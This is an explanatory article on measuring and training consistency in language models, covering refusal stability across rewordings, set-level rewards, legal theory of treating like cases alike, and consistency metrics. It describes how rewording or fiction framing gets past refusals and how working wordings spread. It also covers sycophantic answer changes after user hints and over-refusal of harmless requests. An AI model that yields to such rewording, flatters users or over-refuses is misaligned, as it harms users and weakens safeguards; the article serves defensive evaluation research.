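# Training language models to treat like cases alike with set-level rewards

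## What does treating like cases alike ask of a language model?

People have long demanded that judges, examiners and officials treat like cases alike, giving the same decision to two people in the same position. Researchers now demand this of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Here, like cases are inputs that should get the same treatment under a stated standard, though they differ in wording, person or setting. Someone who asks about a medicine in clumsy English should get the same facts as someone who asks in polished English. A model should refuse to help build a bomb whether the request is a plain question or part of a short story. Checking whether a model treats like cases alike requires comparing several of its answers.

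A prompt is the text that goes into a model, and the answer is the text that comes out. To build an answer, the model gives every possible next piece of text a probability, the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. This is called sampling, and it means the same prompt can produce different answers. A refusal is an answer in which the model declines the request in the prompt. Developers decide when a model should refuse. In the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told them to follow instructions except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that helps only within safe limits. The company has since reorganised that document around five underlying values, as it explained in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

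### Two assistants with one refusal rate

Suppose a tester writes 100 harmful requests in ten wordings each, for a total of 1,000 prompts. Assistant A refuses every wording of 90 requests and answers every wording of the other 10. Assistant B refuses nine wordings of every request and answers the tenth. Both refuse 900 prompts, so a safety report that gave only the overall refusal rate would show 90% for either one.

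A and B give different results once somebody tries more than one wording of a request. Further attempts don't help with A. B answers one wording in ten, so a person who tries *k* different wordings, picked at random, has *k* chances in ten of finding the one that works.

| Wordings tried for each request | Requests that A answers | Requests that B answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 on average |
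| 3 | 10 | 30 on average |
| 5 | 10 | 50 on average |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |

Users can also share the wordings that work, so each user doesn't have to find them alone. *Open Problems with Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about users who claim to be nurses to get medical information. It argues that people find the claim that works and tell others, so a developer needs a way of deciding that holds up even when users largely know what it is. Once one person has posted B's weak wording of a request, B no longer protects against that request from anyone who has seen the post.

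An assistant can be consistent and still fail. A helps everyone who makes one of its ten bad requests, at the first attempt and however they word it, so its failures are perfectly consistent. An assistant that answers all 1,000 harmful prompts is perfectly consistent too. Some evidence suggests that the difference between consistency and success matters outside toy examples. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a test of whether models apply the same concept in the same way across related prompts. In its medical case study, the more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after controlling for scores on standard benchmarks. This is an association in one field, and it doesn't show that consistency causes the errors.

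Agreement among answers is some evidence that they are correct. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) includes plots of 30 sampled answers to each of four questions, in which the correct answers tend to sit close together and the wrong ones tend to scatter. But this tendency doesn't help with A's ten requests, where the wrong answers also sit close together.

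### An answer as a policy

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, includes a version of this thinking in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes Claude's intended character. Anthropic asks the model to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to look for the best response to all the people who might plausibly have sent it. It reasons that because so many people with different purposes write to Claude, Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Its example is a question about which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. A few of the senders may mean harm, but most are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably say which chemicals to keep apart and why.

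The same exercise can also lead Claude to refuse. In Anthropic's view, some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a million could use the help to hurt others. Claude can help with other tasks even if most senders have bad intentions, because the harm they could do is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), its January 2026 announcement of the document, Anthropic called the document a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behavior, but conceded that the model's outputs might not always live up to it. The thought experiment imagines different people sending the same message, so it does not cover the tester's 1,000 prompts, which make the same request in different words. A model could choose a sensible policy for each message and still choose different policies for two messages that ask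 for the same thing. Anthropic comes closest to this problem when it adds that thinking in policies can help with users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

### How training shapes the answers

Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection of writing. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller body of chosen material, adjusting the numbers inside the model until it produces the kind of answer they want. In the simplest form of fine-tuning, the material consists of prompts with example answers, which the model learns to imitate.

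Fine-tuning can aim at consistency directly. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) start from cases in which a model responds well to a plain prompt but badly when the prompt includes something irrelevant. For example, a model may agree with a wrong answer to a sum after the user mentions liking it, or refuse a direct request for help making a bomb but fulfil the request when it is framed as realistic fiction. Their method, consistency training, takes the model's own answer to the plain prompt and trains the model to give that answer to the altered prompt too. They argue that some problems of this kind are better understood as failures of consistency than as a search for the ideal response. They acknowledge that the method teaches no new good behavior. It extends whatever the model already does with plain prompts to altered ones,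 which helps if the model refuses the plain request for a bomb but would not fix Assistant A.

In reinforcement learning, the model samples answers, some procedure gives each answer a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. The reward may come from a person's judgement, a second model that grades the answer, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. It usually depends on only one prompt and one answer, which makes it a per-response reward.

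Under a per-response reward that gives one point for each refusal of a harmful prompt and none for each answer, Assistants A and B both average 0.9. This reward would still push either of them toward refusing more, but it ignores how the remaining failures are grouped. If B learns to refuse one more prompt, it will refuse one more request in all its wordings, while A must learn to refuse ten more prompts to make the same gain. The reward gives each of those corrections the same credit. A developer who cares about whole requests may therefore want a set-level reward, a score computed from several answers together. *Poly-EPO* (2026) describes one form, in which every answer in a sampled set receives the same training signal, and recommends it where the answers must show some property collectively.

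### The sets worth comparing

An equivalence set is a group of prompts that a designer declares to be like cases, such as ten wordings of one harmful request. The model's answers must match on whatever the standard covers, whether that is the decision, the facts or the level of help. Their wording can differ, since two refusals in different words are still the same treatment.

The simplest comparison is between repeated samples of one prompt. If a user asks twice, in the same words, whether it is safe to reheat cooked rice, the model should not say yes the first time and no the second. Models do show this kind of inconsistency. In the experiments in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), models applied written principles for choosing the better of two responses. Across repeated runs with the same principles, one model agreed with itself about 87% of the time on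 whether a principle applied, and about 80.5% of the time on which response the principle favored. Two different models agreed on the favored response about 72% of the time, so a good part of the disagreement occurs even when the model and the wording stay the same.

How much a model's answers vary between identical runs depends on the model and the task. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) tested three models on matching corresponding parts of different formal versions of a law, with five runs for each of three legal provisions. Claude Opus 4.6 gave consistent results on all three provisions, while GPT-5.4 gave inconsistent results on Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, the most complex of them. Even a little randomness can make refusals unreliable when a prompt is repeated. If a model refuses a given prompt nine times in ten, and each attempt is independent, someone who sends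 that prompt ten times has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of getting an answer at least once.

Paraphrases change the words of a question but keep its meaning, as in "Can I freeze cooked rice?" and "Is cooked rice all right to freeze?" In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) built a large collection of paraphrase sets on social and political topics. They also included translations and versions of the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Good paraphrases are feasible to write. The researchers read 657 model-generated English paraphrases on controversial topics and found only three that changed the meaning, all subtly.

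A counterfactual pair consists of two prompts that are identical except for one attribute that should not matter. For example, two people ask how to prepare for an interview for the same job, but one mentions being a woman and the other mentions being a man. Both should learn the same things about the job and how to get it. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) limits this requirement to the core information, which should not depend on who is asking. Tone may vary with the person, and a learning platform or a health coach should adapt to someone's history.

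A set can also contain different cases that fall under one rule. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days. One customer brings back a kettle on day 29 and another brings back a toaster on day 28, and an assistant that applies the rule evenly refunds both. The facts differ as well as the wording, so the model has to classify both returns as within the limit. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports a similar test, in which researchers gave models a single ethical stance and then a series of scenarios with minimal variations. The models failed to stay consistent with their own earlier judgments. People are not perfectly consistent either. Moore and colleagues found that the large models of 2024 were at least as consistent on value questions as their 165 human participants.

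A contrast pair is two prompts that look similar but should get different treatment. If a third customer brings back a kettle on day 31, the case resembles the first customer's in everything except the one fact that the shop's rule is about. Anthropic gives a starker pair in Claude's constitution. Claude should tell a user how to whittle a knife, but should withhold the instructions from a user who wants to whittle a knife in order to kill a sister. The question about household gases has a similar partner, since Anthropic wants Claude to hesitate more over a demand for detailed step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home. The two prompts share a topic and most of their vocabulary, but the second is not a paraphrase of the first.

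### Two ways to fail

A model can fail by treating like cases differently or by treating unlike cases the same. Assistant B fails in the first way, as does a model that gives the woman thinner interview advice than the man. A model that refuses both questions about the knife, or answers both, fails in the second way. Refusing the harmless question because it resembles the harmful one is over-refusal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) lists this among the faults of too much caution, describing it as misidentifying a request as harmful based on its "superficial features".

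A developer can easily avoid either failure by accepting the other. A model that refuses every prompt will never treat two like cases differently, but it will be useless, and Anthropic tells Claude not to regard an unhelpful response as automatically safe. A model that reacts to every small difference between prompts will seldom treat unlike cases alike, but anyone can change its response by rewording a request. The model that always refuses would get full marks on a test built only from equivalence sets but would fail on contrast pairs, so a fair test needs both.

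A model should sometimes give different answers to identical prompts. Moore and colleagues mention software that uses a model to populate a mock social network with many different users. The designer of such software wants the simulated users' answers to vary the way real people's do.

All of this assumes that somebody has already decided which cases are alike, and reading the prompts closely is not enough to decide that. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares the shaping of AI behavior with legal reasoning, draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that any two cases are alike in infinitely many ways and different in infinitely many ways. The kettle and the toaster differ in price, weight and color, and only the shop's rule makes the date of purchase the relevant difference. A language model often has to work without a rule that clear.

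## Who decides which cases are alike?

The shop chose its own rule, which doesn't follow from the principle that like cases should be treated alike. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much the principle adds once someone has decided what makes cases alike.

Aristotle's formula, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, is that two people's shares should be in the same ratio as whatever entitles them to a share. If an employer pays by the hour, and one worker works six hours and another three, a fair division of 90 coins is 60 and 30. An employer who paid by need or by skill would divide the coins differently and could still claim to follow the formula. Aristotle himself wrote that everyone agrees shares should follow merit, but that supporters of democracy take merit to be free birth, supporters of oligarchy wealth, and supporters of aristocracy virtue.

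### Is the principle empty?

The legal scholar Peter Westen took this point much further in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). He argued that the principle of treating like cases alike means nothing until outside values determine which people and which treatments are alike, and that once we have those values we no longer need the principle. He thought it caused so much confusion that people should stop appealing to it.

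*The Substance of Equality* (Waldron, 1991), a review of Westen's later book on the subject, illustrates the argument with voting. The rule that votes should be weighted by people's capacity to reason gives equal votes to citizens who are equal in that capacity and unequal votes to those who are not, without mentioning equality. Both sides of a dispute can also claim the principle. If a police force sets a minimum height, one side can point out that it treats short men and short women exactly alike, and the other that it turns away a larger share of the women who apply.

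Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, replied that Westen had proved only the obvious, that equality is not enough by itself. He argued that we still need it because no other concept implies that treating people differently matters at all. Westen answered in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals* (1983) that equality is empty because of what the word means. Waldron accepts much of Westen's analysis but thinks it stops too early, because people arguing about which standard to adopt often fall back on a deeper idea of equality, such as the equal worth of human beings. Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, formalized the maxim and derived Aristotle's proportionality from it. They concluded that the maxim is not vacuous, but that it settles far more cases than most people would want, often in ways that few philosophers would accept.

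A developer testing a language model can know that two cases should be treated alike without knowing the right answer to either. Suppose a model scores job applications out of ten. Perhaps nobody can say whether a given application deserves a six or a seven, but the developer can still be sure that changing the applicant's name should not change the score. If it does, at least one of the two scores is wrong, though the developer doesn't know which. Westen's charge that the principle is superfluous therefore seems too strong for language model testing, because it assumes that the tester knows the right answer to each case.

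### When the first decision was wrong

Strauss (2002) asks the general question in the title *Must Like Cases Be Treated Alike?* It is hardest to say yes when the court decided the first case wrongly. In *Precedent and Fairness*, Perry (2023) distinguishes a strong version of the principle from a weak one. The strong version says that treating one case a certain way makes it fair to treat every like case the same way. Perry rejects this because it would imply that once a court had executed one innocent defendant, it would be fair to execute the next. The weak version applies only if the court decided the first case correctly.

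Perry argues that the weak version adds something to what a court should already do, because courts often don't know which of two conflicting decisions is correct. Suppose the earlier decision has a 0.4 chance of being correct and the court's present view has a 0.6 chance. Following the earlier decision then has a 0.4 chance of being both correct and fair, while departing from it has a 0.6 chance of being correct only. Following it is better if fairness is worth more than half as much as correctness, though Perry admits to having no way of weighing the two. This argument doesn't justify repeating an answer known to be wrong. If a developer finds that a model recommended a dangerous dose to one user, fairness is no reason to let it recommend the same dose to the next.

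In other cases the first decision was acceptable, but a different one would have been too. Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases be Treated Alike?*, imagines that any sentence from 8 to 12 years would suit an armed robbery, that one court chose 10, and asks whether the next court must also choose 10 for an identical robbery. A robber who gets 12 might reasonably suspect prejudice, and uniform sentences would remove that suspicion. But Marmor thinks published reasons and appeals may do this better, since a prejudiced judge can always find some difference between two cases. Predictable decisions are also valuable, but they make it harder for courts to experiment and learn from the results. Marmor reaches no firm conclusion. Chatbots receive many requests that a careful person could defend either answering or declining, and requiring uniformity in those cases needs its own justification.

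### Putting a number on likeness

Computer scientists have given the principle a mathematical form. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues consider a system that assigns each person a set of probabilities over possible outcomes, such as a 90% chance of a loan and a 10% chance of a rejection. Write M(x) and M(y) for the probabilities that two people, x and y, receive. Let d be a measure of how far apart the people are for the purpose at hand, and D a measure of how far apart their probabilities are. The system is fair, on this definition, if for every pair of people

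D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between the two probabilities of a yes. Suppose two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, and the system approves one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6. The difference is 0.3, which is more than 0.1, so the system violates the condition. If the first applicant's probability stays at 0.9, the second's must be at least 0.8.

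The formula takes the distance of 0.1 between these applicants as given. If the lender measures them differently and puts them 0.4 apart, the same approvals satisfy the inequality. Choosing the distance is therefore the moral decision, and the inequality only enforces it. Dwork and colleagues treat the distance as coming from outside the system, perhaps from a regulator or a civil rights organization, and want it open to public debate. Waldron makes a similar point about measurement. Two objects may weigh 15.71 and 16.01 ounces on a laboratory balance and one pound each on a grocer's scale, and the right instrument depends on why we are weighing them.

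The condition limits how differently a system may treat similar people, but it never requires the system to treat different people differently. A lender that approved everyone with probability 0.5 would satisfy it under any distance measure. The condition also compares probabilities, not the outcomes that are sampled from them. If a model refuses each of two paraphrases with probability 0.9, the probabilities are equal, so the condition holds even if the distance between the paraphrases is zero. Yet in 18% of paired attempts, the model will refuse one wording and answer the other. Whoever writes the standard has to specify whether like cases should get the same probabilities or the same answer.

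### Changing one fact about a person

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) instead compares a person with an imagined version of the same person who belongs to a different group, such as another race or sex. A prediction is counterfactually fair if its probabilities would have been the same for both. To work out what else would have been different about the person, the designer needs a causal model, which describes which facts about a person cause which others.

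"Counterfactual Fairness" gives an example from car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, and members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges that group, even if it doesn't use race to set prices. The insurer passes a test that changes only the race on an application, because the price stays the same. It fails under counterfactual fairness, because a person of a different race might have bought a car of a different color.

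The counterfactual pairs in tests of language models usually work like the edited insurance application. Changing "Mary" to "Mark" on a CV does not remove the years that Mary spent at home with small children. A model that marks down every career break could pass this test and still put women at a disadvantage. Whether that is unfair depends on what a break indicates about how well someone would do the job, which the edited pair cannot show. To build a causal model, the designer has to take a position on this. But several causal models can fit the same data and imply different outcomes for Mary had she been a man, so this approach also leaves a choice to the designer.

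### How designers build equivalence sets

Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, says that a court following an earlier decision ascribes likeness to the two cases by choosing which of their differences to ignore, rather than discovering that they are alike. The designer of an equivalence set does the same, often for thousands of prompts at once, and usually hands much of the work to software.

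*ParaGuard*, a collection of about 10,000 prompts for testing whether models refuse harmless requests inconsistently, was built in the usual way. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, began with 2,000 prompts from existing tests and produced five variants of each. They changed individual words, made the tone more or less formal, swapped keywords for softer or harder ones, or rewrote the whole request. Software then checked each variant. One program converted the meaning of each prompt into a list of numbers, and a variant had to score at least 0.60 out of 1 for similarity to the original. Another check removed variants that shared too many characters with the original, and a third kept only prompts with a middling safety score.

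A variant counts as like the original if their similarity score is at least 0.60, which is a fairly loose standard. The score is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, so 0.60 allows an angle of about 53 degrees from the original. Two variants could each pass and in principle be 106 degrees apart, with a similarity below zero. Changing the keywords also risks changing the meaning. "How do I stop my neighbor's dog barking?" might become "How do I silence my neighbor's dog?", which someone could read as a threat to the dog. A model that answers the first question and asks what the user means by the second is responding to a real difference, but the test would count this against it if the second reply looked like a refusal.

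A language model can judge meaning directly instead. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had several models paraphrase factual questions and asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning. They also measured how varied the paraphrases were. The table gives their results for four of the models. Its last column adds the chance that all five paraphrases in a set would keep the meaning if errors were independent.

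| Model writing the paraphrases | Paraphrases that keep the meaning | Highly varied paraphrases | Chance that all five keep the meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.7% | 74.4% | 11% |
| Hallucination-R1-3B | 87.5% | 80.4% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.4% | 55.2% | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.7% | 5.1% | 94% |

Qwen3-8B produced the most faithful paraphrases, but it changed the wording so little that they would barely test a model. Without filtering, a set of five from Qwen2.5-3B would nearly always contain at least one question whose meaning had changed. DeepSeek-V3 graded its own paraphrases as well as the other models', so its 96.4% is somewhat suspect. Human readers found a far lower rate of changed meanings in Moore and colleagues' paraphrases, though those used different questions and a different paraphraser.

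Yu and colleagues trained Hallucination-R1-3B to write paraphrases that lead another model into a wrong answer, and changing the question's meaning is an easy way to do that. They gave no reward for paraphrases that the judge found unfaithful, but the training still favors unfaithful paraphrases that the judge misses. Human readers should therefore check at least a sample, particularly among the paraphrases that produced failures.

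If a set groups cases that differ in a way that matters, using it in a test produces a false report of inconsistency, and using it in training rewards the model for ignoring that difference.

### When the attribute should change the answer

Software can build counterfactual pairs even more easily, by replacing "my wife" with "my husband" or a user's age of 30 with 70. Some replacements produce nonsense, such as a pregnant husband. Others produce a sensible sentence that needs a different answer. Doctors warn against giving aspirin to a child with a fever because of Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness, but most adults with a fever can take aspirin. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration halved the recommended starting dose of the sleeping drug zolpidem for women, because they clear the drug more slowly than men. A model that recommended the old dose to everyone would pass a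 test for equal treatment of the sexes, even though that dose is too high for women.

However, a statistical difference between groups does not always justify treating their members differently. Young men have more car accidents than young women, but since December 2012 European Union law has required insurers to treat them as alike and offer both the same premiums for the same cover. Similarly, women earn less than men on average, but a model that tells a woman to ask for a lower salary for that reason gives her worse advice.

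Waldron describes a test that helps separate these cases. The only redhead at a party announces that redheads should always get a double helping of cake. He seems to have chosen the rule because it favors him, so we doubt that he would apply it if it favored someone else. Personalization is easier to defend when the designer can state the reason in advance, connect it to what the user is trying to achieve, and accept it for everyone it covers. The zolpidem rule passes because patients of either sex want a safe dose, and how fast the drug clears affects which dose is safe. The salary rule fails because the woman wants good pay as much as the man does.

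A model should not guess an attribute just because it is relevant. A user called Mary may be asking about a pill for her father, so the model cannot infer the patient's sex from her name. If the dose depends on the patient's sex and the user has not mentioned it, the model can ask, or give both doses and say which is for which sex.

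## How is consistency across a set of answers measured?

A tester can measure consistency by running the model on every prompt in an equivalence set and checking how closely the answers match. Two measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders, as happens with the assistants from the opening example. Assistant A fails on every wording of ten requests, while assistant B fails on one wording of every request.

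### Counting matches and passes

The agreement rate is the share of pairs of answers in a set that match, averaged over all the sets. Ten answers make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. A treats all ten wordings of a request alike, so every pair matches and A scores 1.0. B's nine refusals make 36 matching pairs and its one non-refusal matches none of them, so B scores 36/45, or 0.8. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, along with a simpler one, the share of the most common answer, which is 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B. The simpler measure has a high minimum in small sets. At least two of any three yes-or-no answers are the same, so a model that answered by flipping a coin would average 0.75.

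Unlike the previous two measures, the all-pass rate depends on which answers are acceptable. It is the share of sets in which every answer is acceptable. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare it with the any-pass rate, the share of sets with at least one acceptable answer. They treat a high any-pass rate on factual questions as a sign that the model has the knowledge, since it is unlikely to guess the right city among thousands. This reasoning doesn't apply to refusals, because a model choosing at random between refusing and complying would be right half the time.

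| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average refusal rate | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement rate | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Share of the most common answer | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| All-pass rate | 90% | 0% |
| Any-pass rate | 90% | 100% |

The all-pass rate also depends on how many wordings each set contains. A model that refuses each wording with probability 0.99, independently, passes about 90% of sets of ten but only 37% of sets of a hundred. Its agreement rate is about 0.98 in both cases. An all-pass rate means little unless the tester also reports the set size.

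Some researchers measure spread instead. *RoParQ* (2025) takes the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three wordings of each question, averages it over the questions, and reports the negative base-2 logarithm of that average. Each extra point means the average spread is half as large. On sets of ten, B would score about 1.7 and A's score would be infinite. This makes the scale awkward for very consistent models.

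### Gaps between averages

Fairness tests often compare the averages of two groups. Suppose half the wordings of each request are formal and half are casual. A refuses 90% of each kind, so the gap is zero. If B's weak wordings are all casual, B refuses 100% of the formal prompts and 80% of the casual ones, so the gap is 20 points. If half of the weak wordings are formal instead, the gap is zero, although B is no more consistent than before. The gap shows when a model favors one group, but it misses changes in the model's answers that cancel out between the groups.

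Many results can change in opposite directions with little effect on overall accuracy. Faghih and colleagues compared each model's result on the original wording of a question with its most common result across paraphrases. On a test of common misconceptions, a small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, had the same accuracy by both measures, but the two results differed on 23.12% of the questions. On short factual questions, the stronger GPT-4.1's accuracy differed by only 0.1 points, although 13.94% of its results changed.

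A gap can also shrink without much gain in consistency. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) asked multiple-choice questions with and without a user's hint at a wrong option. The hint made Qwen3-8B choose that option 10.3 percentage points more often, and its answers with and without the hint matched 84.3% of the time. After a basic form of consistency training, the gap fell to 6.6 points, but the share of matching answers rose only to 84.6%. The gap measures only the net shift toward the hinted option, whereas any change of answer, including one due to random sampling, lowers the share that match.

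### The threshold curve

The all-pass rate is strict on large sets, because one failure in a hundred counts the same as a hundred. *SAGE-Eval* (Chen, Davidson and Lake, 2025), which tests whether models apply known safety facts across many everyday scenarios, uses a more gradual measure. Each fact's pass rate is the share of its prompts on which the model responds acceptably. The threshold curve S(τ) is the share of facts whose pass rate is at least τ. At τ = 1 it equals the all-pass rate, and lower values of τ show how many facts come close to a full pass.

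If each harmful request counts as a fact, A's curve is flat at 0.9 for every τ above zero, while B's curve stays at 1 until τ reaches 0.9 and is zero beyond that. The area under a curve summarizes it in one number, but the exact area always equals the average pass rate, so A and B would tie at 0.9. Han and colleagues instead report the average of S(τ) over nine levels of τ: 0, 0.36, 0.68, 0.84, 0.92, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99 and 1. Five of these are above 0.9, where B's curve is at zero. On this measure A scores 0.91 and B scores 0.44. A's lead comes entirely from the spacing of the levels, and choosing that spacing means judging how much near-perfect reliability is worth.

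The number of prompts per fact, which ranges from 36 to 158 in their test data, also affects the result. One failure in 36 puts a fact below the 0.98 level, while a fact with 158 prompts stays above it even with three failures.

### The chance baseline

A model can have a high agreement rate even if its answers don't depend on the question. Suppose it answers yes 93% of the time, whatever the question. Two of its answers are both yes with probability 0.93² and both no with probability 0.07², so they match with probability of about 0.87.

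A common correction rescales the agreement rate C by the level p expected from chance:

(C − p) / (1 − p).

Chance agreement then scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* sets p in this formula according to the test's format, such as 1/2 for a yes-or-no judgment. This corrects for random guessing but not for a tendency to favor one answer. The model that nearly always answers yes would still score (0.87 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.74.

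*Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) sets the baseline at the consistency a model would show if it answered at random but chose each option as often as it does overall. The "excess" is the model's observed consistency minus this baseline, so it is zero for the model that nearly always says yes. B refuses 90% of all prompts, which gives a baseline of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, slightly above its agreement rate of 0.8. B is therefore no more consistent than a program that refuses 90% of prompts at random. A has an excess of 0.18.

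This correction works only if the test includes prompts that call for different answers. On the 1,000 harmful prompts alone, an assistant that rightly refused every one would have an agreement rate of 1.0 and a baseline of 1.0, so its excess would be zero.

Even a positive excess doesn't show that a model is doing the task. Huynh tested seven small open models on a signalling game. The model knows a hidden pair of objects, such as a grapefruit and a faucet, and must choose one phrase, such as "about the size of a football", from a fixed list to help a partner pick the pair out of 100 possibilities. Each item came in two versions with the phrases in a different order. Huynh scored the choices in three ways, and the excess was positive in all 21 combinations of model and scoring rule.

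In 8 of those 21 combinations, however, the choices were not distinguishable from random ones in how well they would help the partner. The test had only 125 main items, so it could have missed small differences. Across the combinations, the excess and the distance from random choice correlated at only 0.30. These models were far smaller than today's leading systems, so the figures may not apply to larger models. The underlying problem still applies to them, because a model of any size can respond reliably to a feature of the prompt that has nothing to do with the task.

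### Agreement and correctness

A model's accuracy limits how high or low its agreement rate can be. If it gets 80% of questions right in one wording and 60% in another, at least 20% of its answers must differ between the two. If it gets 95% right in both, it must answer at least 90% of the questions correctly both times. A high agreement rate from an accurate model may therefore reflect little more than its accuracy.

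Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, examined the two properties together, using GPT-3.5's own paraphrases and translations of the questions it was tested on. They illustrate a consistent error with a model that names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in English and Marrakesch in German, when the capital is Rabat. The table extends that example to all four combinations. Its last two columns give the expected results if a tester randomly picks two different wordings of each of the 100 harmful requests.

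| Result for two wordings | Example | Assistant A | Assistant B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent, right | Rabat, Rabat | 90 | 80 |
| Consistent, wrong | Marrakesh, Marrakesch | 10 | 0 |
| Inconsistent, first answer right | Rabat, Marrakesch | 0 | 10 |
| Inconsistent, first answer wrong | Marrakesh, Rabat | 0 | 10 |

Both assistants get 90 first answers right. An agreement rate alone would combine the first two rows, so A would look better than B and readers couldn't tell that A is consistently wrong on ten requests.

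Ohmer and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was more consistent when its original English answer was right. They argue that a repeated error is better evidence of a shared understanding behind the two versions than a repeated right answer. A model could learn the right answer separately in each language, but it is less likely to learn the same mistake twice. Repeated errors are also more dangerous for users, because rephrasing the question will not expose them.

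They also asked the same English question twice to see how much of the inconsistency came from random sampling. On questions about Olympic downhill medallists, the answers matched 88.9% of the time for identical prompts and 61.5% for paraphrases. Random sampling could account for about 11 of the 38.5 percentage points of disagreement between paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues dealt with the same problem by turning random sampling off.

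### When do two answers match?

With multiple-choice questions, the tester only has to compare letters. Short factual answers need a list of accepted forms, such as Berlin, Berlino and Berlijn. Longer answers need a measure of similarity. The simplest is word overlap, the share of the shorter answer's words that also appear in the longer one. By this measure, the contradictory answers "You can take these together" and "You can not take these together" overlap completely, while the refusals "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, this is something I won't do" share only one word in five.

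Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, are less affected by rewording. But two answers on the same topic can have similar embeddings even if they contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 judge whether two answers were the same or contradictory. Comparing every pair is a lot of work, since 490 questions in ten wordings each require 22,050 comparisons for every model tested.

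To save computation, researchers can have the judge label each answer separately, for example as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and then compare the labels. But two answers can disagree and still get the same label. If the right answer to a sum is 14, and a model answers 12 to one wording of the question and 15 to another, both answers are labelled "incorrect" and count as a match. For this reason, Faghih and colleagues scored their mathematics questions both by correctness and by the number given.

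### Errors from the judging model

A judging model can also be inconsistent. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed between 0.13% and 0.24% of its verdicts when it judged identical material again, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges chose repeatedly between the same pairs of responses. Their verdicts flipped about 14% of the time on average, and one judge's verdicts flipped 56% of the time on one question. Choosing the better of two decent responses is probably harder than recognising a refusal, so these rates may overstate the problem for tests of refusals.

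Even a modest error rate in the judge distorts a measure that covers a whole set. Suppose a model correctly refuses all ten wordings of every request, and the judge mislabels 5% of answers at random. Two labels from the same set will differ 9.5% of the time. All ten labels will be correct in only about 60% of sets (0.95¹⁰), so the model's measured all-pass rate will be about 60% when its true rate is 100%.

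The judge may also react to the differences being tested. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports that judges sometimes changed their verdict on a passage from neutral to biased after researchers added noise that didn't change its meaning. If a judge reads the user's message along with the answer, clumsy English in the message could change its verdict on an equally good answer.

Repeated judging can help. Han and colleagues describe SAGE-Eval's voting rule, under which a first verdict of pass is final, but a fail is judged twice more and the majority of the three verdicts decides. If the judge erred 5% of the time, independently on each verdict, this rule would reduce false failures to about 0.5% and raise the perfect model's apparent all-pass rate on sets of ten from 60% to about 95%. False passes would stay at about 5%. However, Han and colleagues ran their judge at a setting that removes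 most of its randomness, so its second and third verdicts will usually repeat the first.

A tester can also use several different judges, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, ten such judges are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones, which matches the researchers' estimate. Any number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to at most about five independent ones. The researchers recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that the judges share.

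Errors that the judges share can raise the agreement rate. If every judge mistakes a polite lecture followed by bomb-making instructions for a refusal, a model that answers all ten wordings that way will get the same wrong label ten times.

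## How stable are refusals and safety warnings when the wording changes?

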